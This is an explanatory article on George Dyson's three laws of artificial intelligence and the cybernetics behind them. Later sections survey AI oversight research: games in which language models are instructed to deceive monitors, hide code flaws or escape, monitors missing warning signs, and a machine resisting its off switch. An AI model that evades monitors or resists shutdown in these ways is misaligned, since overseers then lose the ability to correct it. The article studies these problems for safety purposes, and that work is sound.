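# George Dyson's three laws of artificial intelligence and the paradox of controllability

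## Dyson's three laws and the argument they form

In February 2019, the historian of technology George Dyson published together three laws of artificial intelligence, which are short statements about complexity, control and understanding. The first, from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, concerns what a controller needs to control anything. The second, from the mathematician John von Neumann, concerns the description of complex systems. The third, Dyson's own, is that whatever people can understand is too simple to be intelligent. Dyson concluded that people may well build an intelligent machine without understanding it, and that nobody will be able to prove that such a machine is good.

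Dyson (born 1953) is the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. He dropped out of high school, lived for three years in a tree house on the Pacific coast and built kayaks, according to *Where will our inventions lead?* (Chivers, 2020), a review of his book *Analogia*. His earlier books include *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) and *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), both about the origins of computing. He does not claim to be a scientist. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), he describes his method as going into the past and finding "the stories that people forgot". The laws are likewise a historian's summary of what the founders of computing thought, and he offers no derivation of them.

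### The laws as Dyson gave them in 2019

All three laws stand near the end of an essay of 12 February 2019 on Edge, the online salon of the literary agent John Brockman. The essay also appears in Brockman's book *Possible Minds*. Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, takes his problem from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener warned in 1949 of control systems beyond human control. The first stored-program computers were arriving just then, and they needed programmers to supervise them directly, so the warning seemed to lose its force. Dyson thinks it has regained it. His laws, closely paraphrased, are these:

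1. An effective control system "must be as complex as the system it controls". Dyson calls this Ashby's Law.
2. A complex system "constitutes its own simplest behavioral description", an idea he credits to von Neumann. The simplest complete model of an organism is the organism, and an attempt to reduce its behavior to a formal description makes matters more complicated.
3. A system simple enough to understand will not be complicated enough to behave intelligently, and a system complicated enough to behave intelligently "will be too complicated to understand".

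Some of these terms have technical meanings in cybernetics. A regulator, or controller, is whatever acts to keep a system's outcomes within an acceptable set. Variety is Ashby's measure of how much a system can do, given as the number of its distinguishable states or moves, or as the logarithm of that number in bits. Dyson uses "complex" for what Ashby measured as variety. A model of a system is a description, or a second system, whose states correspond to the original's closely enough to predict it.

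Dyson points to a loophole in the third law: "It is entirely possible to build something without ..." He argues that a person could build a working brain without fully knowing how brains work, so the lack of a theory of intelligence is no reason to stop worrying about superhuman intelligence in machines. He adds that no supervision of algorithms by programmers and their ethical advisers can close the loophole. He therefore calls "provably 'good' AI" a myth and says that people's relationship with true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof".

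Six weeks earlier, Edge had published another essay by Dyson that is easy to confuse with this one. *Childhood's End* (Dyson, 2019), dated 1 January, argues that humans are losing control over computing. In Dyson's account, the people who wrote the instructions once controlled the machines, but then codes began to copy themselves and machines began to instruct other machines, until hardly anyone had "their hands on the wheel". The essay shares its examples and some of its phrases with "The Third Law", but it contains none of the three laws. It bases its case for loss of control on Dyson's interpretation of what search engines, social networks and traffic maps have become.

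### How the wording developed

The sentence that became the third law in the 2019 essay was already in Dyson's 1997 book, *Darwin Among the Machines*. *Global Intelligence* (Manvar and Zafuta, 2011), a student paper on the book, quotes it in almost its present form, along with Dyson's name for it, "the central paradox of artificial intelligence". According to the paper, Dyson reached the idea while trying to define intelligence. He could not locate intelligence in any single part of a person or a machine, since the smallest parts all do rather simple jobs, so he took it to belong to large, complicated systems as wholes. The paper also quotes the book's recipe for creating such a system, which already outlines the 2019 loophole: make things complicated enough, then wait for something to happen by accident.

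The same book contains the ideas behind the other two laws, in separate discussions. Dyson uses Ashby's law to explain why a control system must work in fine detail, and he attributes the failure of centrally planned economies to inattention to detail rather than ideology. Elsewhere, he reports von Neumann's belief that the simplest description of a complex network's behavior is the network itself, and that describing it in formal logic might be impossible regardless of computing power.

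In *CODE*, a June 1998 conversation with Brockman about how software grows, Dyson gave the first law as Ashby's rule that control systems have to be "at least as complex" as the systems they control. He concluded that nobody could write something as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, so programmers have to assemble it from autonomous pieces that already work. The words "at least" make the law a minimum. The 2019 version omits them, though nothing in it suggests that Dyson had come to think a controller could be too complex.

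The third law got its title in January 2004, when Brockman asked his contributors for laws worthy of carrying their names. Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) lists "Dyson's Law of Artificial Intelligence" without Ashby's or von Neumann's law. The cosmologist John Barrow similarly proposed that no universe simple enough to understand could produce a mind capable of understanding it, and the writer Kevin Kelly offered "Power, understanding, control. Pick any two." Jordan Mejias reported on the exercise for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that month, and Edge's translation, *Only the Salon Knows the Answer* (2004), describes a parlor game "partly earnest but also beset with irony". A "law" in this setting is closer to a maxim than to a law of physics.

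Dyson returned to the idea in *Turing's Cathedral*. In the passages collected in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*, he calls the sentence "the paradox of artificial intelligence" and immediately follows it with a way around it, Alan Turing's suggestion of building a machine with the curiosity of a child and letting its intelligence evolve. Dyson also states von Neumann's idea in his own voice, writing of networks "of molecules, people, or ideas".

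*Analogia* (2020) seems to repeat all three laws. Bits and Bobs' *James Cham tweeted a gem* (2025) reproduces them from the end of what Cham calls Dyson's book on analog computing, a description that fits *Analogia*. This version differs slightly from the essay, giving Ashby's Law its full title, the law of requisite variety, and adding "such as an algorithm" to the second law as an example of a formal description. In another passage of *Analogia*, quoted in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021), Dyson applies the loophole to the history of invention, observing that some inventors start from a theory of how a thing should work, while others succeed by "building something that works before understanding it".

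### What Dyson means by "analog"

Most of "The Third Law" is about the claim in its subtitle, "The Future of Computing is Analog". Dyson concedes that no precise line divides analog from digital computing. In general, a digital computer works on integers and strings of bits, in discrete steps of time, while an analog computer works on continuous quantities. For example, someone could find the middle of a road by measuring its width and halving the number, which gives an answer to the nearest unit on the tape. They could also stretch a string across the road and fold it in half, which computes the answer without numbers or a program.

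For Dyson, the most important feature of analog computing is that it has no program. Its complexity, he writes, lies "in network topology, not in code", meaning in what connects to what. Information travels as a continuous quantity, such as the relative frequency of pulses in a nerve, so small errors do little harm. Nature uses digital code to store and copy genes, but for intelligence and control it relies on nervous systems, which nobody programs. Dyson also claims that very large networks of digital machines have begun to work this way. Each processor runs finite code that somebody wrote, but the network as a whole treats bits in bulk, much as a vacuum tube treats electrons.

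Dyson leads up to his main example with the history of air defense. In 1958, the United States needed a live map of all commercial flights so that it could identify hostile bombers, and it built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to provide one. SAGE led to Sabre, the first integrated system for booking airline seats in real time. Sabre and its successors began as a map of available seats and came to help determine where and when airliners flew.

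A live road-traffic map goes further because it needs no control room. Each car reports its speed and position in exchange for access to the map. Drivers who see a jam turn off, which changes the speeds on both roads and therefore the map that the next drivers respond to. With enough subscribers, the map directs the traffic, although nobody has decided which car should go where. Dyson writes that there is no controlling model "except the system itself", a phrase that anticipates his second law.

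Chivers, reviewing *Analogia*, complained that the picture Dyson sees in the contrast between analog and digital "never quite revealed itself". Scientists at an Edge meeting, in a discussion published on 14 August 2019, objected more precisely to Dyson's comparison of the two kinds of computing to two kinds of infinity. The whole numbers are countable, unlike the points on a line, and even a short piece of a line contains as many points as the whole line. Dyson argued that digital machines stay on the countable side however many transistors people add, while organisms compute on the continuous side, where the smallest system "has the full power of the continuum".

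The computer designer W. Daniel Hillis asked Dyson whether he was making too much of the distinction between analog and digital. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. Hillis saw only an engineering choice, because every real signal contains noise and both kinds of design have ways of handling it. Analog designs usually filter out some frequencies, while digital designs disallow some amplitudes. Either can represent a quantity to arbitrary precision, given enough resources. Hillis added that a real signal doesn't behave like a mathematical line, because cutting it in half doubles the noise relative to the signal that remains. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld said that the power an analog system needs for a given precision can be calculated exactly, since smaller fluctuations require proportionately more power.

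Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing, thought Claude Shannon had settled the matter in the 1940s. Shannon showed that a continuous signal with noise, limited power and limited bandwidth is in effect digital, because it can carry only a limited number of bits per second. In the standard case of Gaussian noise, the limit is *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second, where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. A line 3,000 hertz wide, with a signal a thousand times as strong as the noise, can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second.

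Hillis also noticed that "analog" had several meanings. It can mean that a computation is continuous, that its structure resembles its subject as a map resembles the land, or that its algorithm is inherent in the machine's structure rather than held in a separate store. Discrete circuits can have the second property. The traffic map is analog because it resembles the roads and has no central program, and neither feature depends on continuous quantities. Dyson's concession therefore weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because he kept the claim he cared about, that nature builds intelligent systems "without any digital programming".

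The three laws do not depend on the distinction between analog and digital computing either. They concern how complex a system is, how simply anyone can describe it and whether anyone can understand it, and these questions apply to digital machines as much as to brains. Dyson applied the first law to Windows 95, which he described in the same conversation as one very long number. His forecast that the next revolution in computing will come from analog systems beyond the control of digital programming does depend on the distinction, but it could fail without affecting the laws.

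### The argument in steps

Dyson sets the laws side by side and moves from the loophole to his conclusion in a few sentences. Written out as a single argument, they run as follows:

1. A regulator can control a system only if its complexity matches the system's.
2. A complex system has no complete description simpler than itself.
3. An intelligent system is complex in this sense, so nobody can understand it.
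4. People can build such a system all the same.
5. Its makers will therefore have no proof that it is good, and their trust in it will rest on faith.

Dyson leaves some of the argument's assumptions unstated. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if understanding a system means having a description simpler than the system. Step 5 assumes that proving good behavior requires a description of the whole machine, which by step 2 would be at least as complicated as the machine. By step 1, the programmers and ethical advisers cannot control the machine if they are simpler than it is. If they build a second machine complex enough to control the first, they face the same difficulty in understanding the second.

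Dyson's use of "faith" is easy to misread. In the February essay, the word concerns whether an AI is good. At the August meeting, he applied the same contrast between faith and proof to whether true AI exists at all. He said that others were waiting for proof, but that he was willing to believe without it because a sufficiently intelligent machine would not reveal its intelligence. The art historian Caroline Jones asked whether he meant that people should have faith in the "self-organizing benignity of AI". He said no, and called himself more suspicious than Wiener. The conclusion in step 5 describes the position he expects people to be in, and is not a recommendation to trust the machines.

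The paradox of controllability is that a machine intelligent enough to be worth controlling seems too complex for its makers to understand or control. It combines Ashby's requirement with Dyson's third law, which concerns understanding. The phrase appears in neither of the 2019 essays, and when Dyson wrote of a paradox, in 1997 and again in 2012, he meant the third law alone.

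## The first law: must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

Dyson's first law condenses a theorem about a two-player game. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, described the game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and proved the theorem by counting moves and outcomes. Much of the dispute over the first law is about whether "complexity" is a fair name for what he counted.

### Ashby's game

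One player, R, is the regulator. The other, D, stands for a disturbance, which is anything that could push the outcome out of the acceptable set unless R responds. D picks a row of the table below, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R needs *a* to win. R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and wins every time. It could force *b* or *c* just as easily. Without γ, R still wins against 1 and 2, but against 3 it can only get *b* or *c*, however well it chooses.

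The general bound rests on one feature of this table: no column contains the same outcome twice, so no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Each response can therefore produce *a* against one disturbance at most, and a regulator with *c* responses can bring at most *c* disturbances to *a*. The same limit applies to every other outcome. If there are *r* disturbances, they must spread over at least *r*/*c* outcomes. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 8 different outcomes remain. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses a variety of 3, which leaves 6 − 3 = 3. Ashby's law of requisite variety is this inequality:

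*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

The bound is a minimum, and some tables leave R with more outcomes than that. Ashby pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns the possible arrangements in a rectangular table, so no new device can overturn it. Experiments can only establish which table describes a real case.

R also has to find out what D has done, so Ashby gave the law a second form, in which a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the ten million the general would need for complete regulation. The general can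 dictate orders at only 360,000 bits a day, so complete regulation would be impossible even with full information about the enemy.

### Where Dyson's paraphrase goes further

Dyson's version compares the complexity of two systems. Ashby instead compared the number of available responses with the number of disturbances that require different responses to reach a given goal. His table doesn't measure how complicated either player is inside.

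*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with a counting game that shows how variety differs from complexity. Two players take turns raising a count by one, two, three or four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can open with 1 and then answer every move of *k* with 5 − *k*, which takes the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. This rule fits on one line and beats an opponent of any intelligence. The player needs four responses to match the opponent's four moves, since a player who could not add four could not answer an opponent who adds one. The law requires this variety, but the player can have it without being complex in any ordinary sense.

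The variety required also depends on what the regulator is for. Ashby's example of a purely passive defense is the tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. He contrasted it with a fencer, who wears no armor and must answer each attack with a suitable parry. Both defenses keep the same variables within limits, but only the fencer's requires a large repertoire of responses.

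Ashby's thermostat falls between the two. A cold flask placed in the heated water bath, a patch of sunlight or a draft from an open door may disturb the water's temperature. The thermostat responds only to that temperature and gets no information about the cause. Since the goal concerns only the temperature, a great many disturbances count as one. Ashby argued that a regulator that works from errors can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature, the less information it receives. It is still useful because small errors are tolerable and give warning of large ones. That kind of regulation fails when the first error is already a disaster, which matters more for powerful AI than for water baths.

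Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that variety has more than one dimension. A heating system may be too weak for a blizzard, or it may be strong enough but measure the temperature only once a year. They also argue that Ashby's law applies to what a system will do in operation rather than what it can do. On this account, an overseer who has the authority to intervene but never uses it has very little variety.

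### The off switch

Suppose Ashby's table had a fourth column, with the outcome "off" in every row. If "off" is acceptable, R needs only this one response, however many disturbances there are. Ashby allowed for such cases by lowering the bound by log *k* when a response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances. For a switch that always works, *k* is the total number of disturbances, and the bound falls to zero. Dyson's first law is therefore false if read literally, because a person can switch off a machine far more complex than any switch.

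But a machine that is off does no work. An overseer who wants both the work and safety has to decide, case by case, whether to let the machine run. Each decision is a single bit and easy to carry out, but the hard part is getting enough information about what the machine is doing to decide correctly.

A more serious reply is that the column contains one outcome only as long as the machine cannot affect what the switch does. Suppose the switch works against 56 of a machine's 64 possible behaviors, while the other 8 resist it and lead to 8 different outcomes. The regulator then needs further responses for those 8, and the bound applies to them as before. A switch lets a simple controller control a complex machine only if its designers can keep the machine from resisting it, which is itself a control problem.

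### Does a good regulator need a model?

Choosing the right response requires information about the system, and Ashby later argued that it requires a model of the system. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) measure success by entropy, Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a result is. Their optimal regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as the situation allows.

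The proof supposes that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in a way that leads to outcome *x* and sometimes in a way that leads to *y*. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall, so it was not optimal. Every response it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model, and they concluded that model-making had changed from optional to compulsory.

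Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper had perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a math paper. Under their definition, a regulator that copies its input counts as a model, and so does one that gives the same response to every state, such as the off switch. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they thought these unnecessarily complex. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a heater that holds a bedroom at a steady 50°C is optimal by this standard.

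Wentworth's repair changes the problem. His regulator receives some data, stores part of it, and only then receives a second batch that determines which task it faces. He assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible, and that the tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one of them. The stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities the regulator ought to assign to the states of the system, given the first batch of data. That is a model in the usual sense, and the regulator needs one because it must choose what to store before the task is revealed.

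Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a similar conclusion about AI agents without requiring them to be optimal. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made up of as many as *n* steps. On each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A world model, for them, is a list of the probabilities *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that the agent's choices alone determine each of these probabilities with an error of at most

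√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps must encode the probability to within about 0.11, and one that can handle 201 steps to within about 0.05.

To extract the model, the researchers offer the agent a choice of two bets. The agent will take a certain action in a certain state *n* times, and it can aim for a particular result either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. As *r* rises, a competent agent switches from the second bet to the first near the expected number of successes. If it switches at about 30 out of 100, the probability of that result is about 0.3. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions.

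Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model. Even capable agents may not know about rare transitions, and the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. The original proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result.

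These theorems support a weaker version of the first law. The more varied and long-range the goals a controller pursues through a system, the more accurately its behavior has to reflect how that system responds. A controller with one immediate goal, such as shutting the system down, may need almost no model of it. Even varied, long-range goals require only a model of what follows from each action, which may be much simpler than the system's internal workings. The theorems also assume that the system follows fixed rules, so they do not strictly apply to overseeing an AI that keeps learning.

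### How well weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor "scalable oversight". Engels and colleagues tried to measure how the supervisor's success depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and fitted lines to the results.

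From those lines they estimated the success of "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The last column of the table assumes a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and uses the number of steps that works best for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
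|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimated rates are therefore poor in all four games, and they fall further as the gap in ability widens. They are also extrapolations. The models were deceptive because the researchers told them to be, the games are simple compared with real work, and all the models are now more than a year old. The differences between the games are probably more informative than the percentages, because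 they indicate that the effect of a gap in ability depends heavily on the task.

A chain of overseers helps only where the task already favors the overseer. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched in some game, and that the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. Direct oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time. With one intermediate overseer, each of the two steps spans 200 points and succeeds 24 percent of the time, but both must succeed, which happens only 6 percent of the time. If Guards instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50 percent of the time, and adding the intermediate overseer raises this to 58 percent.

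Later work suggests that an overseer's general ability may matter less than what it looks for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a test of nine language models as safety monitors. In the condition with the clearest warning signal, the models averaged 60.9 percent accuracy, while a 20-line program scored 100 percent. More capable models did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. When told what to compare, the models scored 99.7 percent or higher. In Ashby's terms, the monitors had enough capacity but were not applying it to the relevant distinction.

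### Where the missing variety could come from

A limited overseer can cope by using a tool that covers one narrow distinction completely, as the 20-line program does. Organizations are a much older way to cope. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, described them as layers that reduce variety on its way up, through summaries and filters, and amplify it on its way down, as staff turn a general instruction into many specific actions. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies his scheme to companies that run AI agents. It includes a channel for severe warnings that bypasses the hierarchy, because a filter that saves a manager's attention can also remove a report the manager needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that timing matters too, because a single audit cannot regulate agents whose behavior keeps varying. It presents this as an application of Ashby's law,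 not a proof.

AI assistants might supply variety that small tools and human staff cannot. In the experiments of *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model watched a conversation between a user and a persuasive, possibly misaligned model, and sent the user private advice. It could not block messages, so it could help only if the user took the advice. An overseer can also have two models argue opposite sides. In earlier experiments, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes, judges were more accurate with this arrangement than when one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. That paper proposes a stricter arrangement for a single model, in which the overseer accepts an answer only after it passes several checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less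 than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

Ashby's own theory explains why such help can work. He added a third party to his game, a controller C, who chooses the target and "whom R must obey". If R is a perfect regulator, C has complete control over the outcome and needs only as many settings as there are targets. A person can therefore direct something much more complex than themselves through an assistant that handles the disturbances. But this assumes that the assistant obeys. Ashby wrote that, according to the law, Hitler's own power of regulation over Germany was "just 1 man-power", although people commonly called his control total. The rest depended on other people carrying out his wishes.

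Controlling the assistants therefore depends on their goals as well as their variety. Chin and colleagues compare the situation to a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company sets constraints and incentives instead of steering the trucks, and it stays in control as long as the drivers' goals agree with its own where they meet. Nobody has yet established that agreement for AI overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a core research gap, made worse by the growing use of AI in AI research, including safety oversight. Adding another assistant to watch the first repeats the problem unless the new one is easier to verify. A short program or a check with a known error rate can be easier to verify, but it covers only what somebody thought to specify.

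Automation also creates more to oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI can increase both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it, so the gap between them may widen or narrow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

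## The second law: is a complex system its own simplest description?

Dyson credits his second law to von Neumann, who put the idea forward more cautiously. In a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, von Neumann raised it as a possibility about the brain's ability to see that two things look alike.

### What von Neumann claimed

Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* starts from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a network of idealized neurons can carry out any behavior that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So anyone who thinks that no mechanism could do what a brain does must have in mind a behavior that they cannot fully describe. Von Neumann still asked whether the network would fit inside a real organism, and whether people can put every existing behavior into words.

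Von Neumann had no doubt that any particular piece of behavior could be described, and thought that denying this amounted to "logical mysticism", but he was unsure whether behavior as a whole could be. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognize triangles with straight sides. But people also recognize triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides, or consist only of shading. The description grows with every addition, its boundaries stay vague, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can see as alike. Von Neumann thought there was no way to tell whether a full definition of visual analogy would fill thousands of volumes, or millions, or more. The simplest definition might be a diagram of the connections in the visual brain.

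He made the general claim only as a possibility, saying it was "not at all certain" that an object of this kind could fail to be its own simplest description. He was speaking of systems far more complex than anything logicians had handled. He put the human nervous system at about ten billion neurons, while the computers of his day had a few thousand or tens of thousands of elements. He still believed that understanding such systems required a new, essentially logical theory, though he expected logic to become more like neurology in the process.

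Von Neumann was bolder in December 1949, in lectures at the University of Illinois that Arthur Burks later edited for the book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He said that a simple automaton is harder to describe than its function, and that the reverse is true of complicated ones. He cited a theorem of Kurt Gödel in support. Burks later asked Gödel which theorem von Neumann might have meant, and part of Gödel's answer concerned Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computer. Its blueprint is short, but no procedure can predict in every case what it will do, so a complete account of its behavior would have to list all the cases. Gödel saw this as the limiting case of what he called von Neumann's conjecture.

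Dyson turned the conjecture into a definition, writing in his essay that the "defining characteristic" of a complex system is that it is its own simplest behavioral description. He also extended it from the visual brain to whole organisms. But von Neumann's candidate for the simplest description was a wiring diagram that treats each neuron as a black box, which leaves out most of the organism.

Defining "complex" as having no simpler description leaves open whether a brain or an AI is complex. Dyson's argument works only if they are, because it starts from the claim that a system is intelligent and concludes that nobody can describe it more simply.

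### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently formalized the idea of a simplest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The first million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program essentially contains the whole record and prints it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

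Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Shortening one by *c* bits or more takes a program of at most *n* − *c* bits, and there are only 2^(*n*−*c*+1) − 1 such programs. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 2^(*c*−1) strings can be shortened that much. For *c* = 10, that is fewer than 1 in 512.

This would support the second law if brains and trained networks were strings picked at random, but they are products of evolution, growth and training, and any regularity in those processes may allow a shorter description. Von Neumann gave an example in his own lecture. After showing how an automaton could build a copy of itself from a complete set of instructions, he remarked that a real gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues". The human genome has about six billion bits, while an adult brain has roughly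 a hundred trillion connections. Experience supplies part of the difference, and nobody knows how much of that detail matters.

Artificial networks are easier to examine. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has 8,320 parameters of 32 bits, or about 266,000 bits in total. "It outputs the largest number" is a far shorter description of the behavior, and on average it is right for 99.92 percent of inputs. A network of average accuracy gets about 13,000 of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs wrong, and a list of those errors would take up roughly as much space as the network itself. Dyson's second law therefore looks plausible for this network if the description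 has to include every error, but it fails if the description may be wrong once in 1,250 cases.

Even the exact behavior probably has a shorter description, namely the training program and its random seed. Running that program on suitable hardware would reproduce all 8,320 parameters, but reading it would not explain how the network finds the largest number. A description can be short and complete without helping anyone understand the system, which is a difficulty for an argument that equates understanding with finding a simpler description.

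Chaitin showed that nobody can prove that a particular large object has no shorter description. Suppose a set of axioms could prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a fact, and print the string. The program needs to contain only the axioms, the search routine and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. But no program that short can print a string of that complexity, so axioms that prove only true statements cannot yield such a proof. Someone could therefore refute the second law for a particular brain or large network by finding a shorter description, but beyond a certain size nobody could prove that the law holds for that system.

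### Ashby's simplified models

Ashby, the source of Dyson's first law, made a point that counts against the second. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he argued that knowledge of only part of a system can still be complete for a given purpose. What he called a homomorphism is a simplified model, which merges some of a system's states and still predicts correctly among the merged ones. His example is a machine with five states:

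| State now | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State next | e | b | a | b | e |

Merging *a* with *d*, and *b* with *e*, leaves three states, each of which determines the next. From *c* the machine goes to *a*, from either *a* or *d* it goes to *b* or *e*, and from then on it stays within {*b*, *e*}. Grouping the states as {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*} does not work, because the machine leaves the first group from *a* but stays in it from *b* and *c*. Someone who knows only that the machine is in the first group cannot tell which group comes next.

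Which merger is useful depends on the question. Suppose that ending in *b* is safe and ending in *e* is a disaster. The three-state model predicts perfectly but is useless here because it merges *b* and *e*. An even smaller model, with the groups {*b*, *d*} and {*a*, *c*, *e*}, can answer this question. The machine never moves between these groups, so two states are enough to predict whether the disaster will happen.

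Dyson's claim that the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself could therefore be true even if the organism is predictable in the ways people care about. For safety, the important question is whether a large system has a small model that distinguishes safe outcomes from harmful ones. Some systems have no such model. For example, if Ashby's five states followed one another in a ring, the only merger that worked would combine all five into one state, which would be useless.

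### The case for provable safety

After presenting the laws, Dyson claims that provably "good" AI is a myth. Some AI researchers are working to build such AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also has an essay in *Possible Minds*. Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. He calls this provably beneficial AI.

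Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out one consequence in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine instead proposes the action and lets the user switch it off, a user who knows the action's true value will allow it only when it is worth 10. The expected value is then 8, so the machine does better by not disabling the switch.

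The second law is no obstacle to this proof, because the proof covers every machine that makes decisions in this way, however complex it is inside. But the proof assumes that the user knows what is good for them and acts on it. To apply the proof to a particular trained network, someone would also have to show that the network makes decisions in this way, and the network's complexity matters for that step.

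David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world (the world model) and a definition of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification). A verifier then has to produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or does so with at least a certain probability. The verifier does not have to explain the whole AI, because it can check individual actions or plans before they are carried out. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

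Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. In Ashby's terms, a world model is a simplified model of everything the AI might affect, and it has to distinguish all the states that the specification treats differently. Describing the world well enough may be harder than describing the AI.

### How long a proof about a network has to be

Gross and colleagues tested how much an explanation of a network helps in proving something about it. They first worked out how their networks find the largest of four numbers. The networks are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to give each item of input a weight. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 with each step up in a number's size, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies the number it attends to.

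They turned this explanation into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst. They estimated the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic needed to carry it out, and these are the averages over all 151 networks:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation: runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
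| Cubic | The network's division into parts: checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
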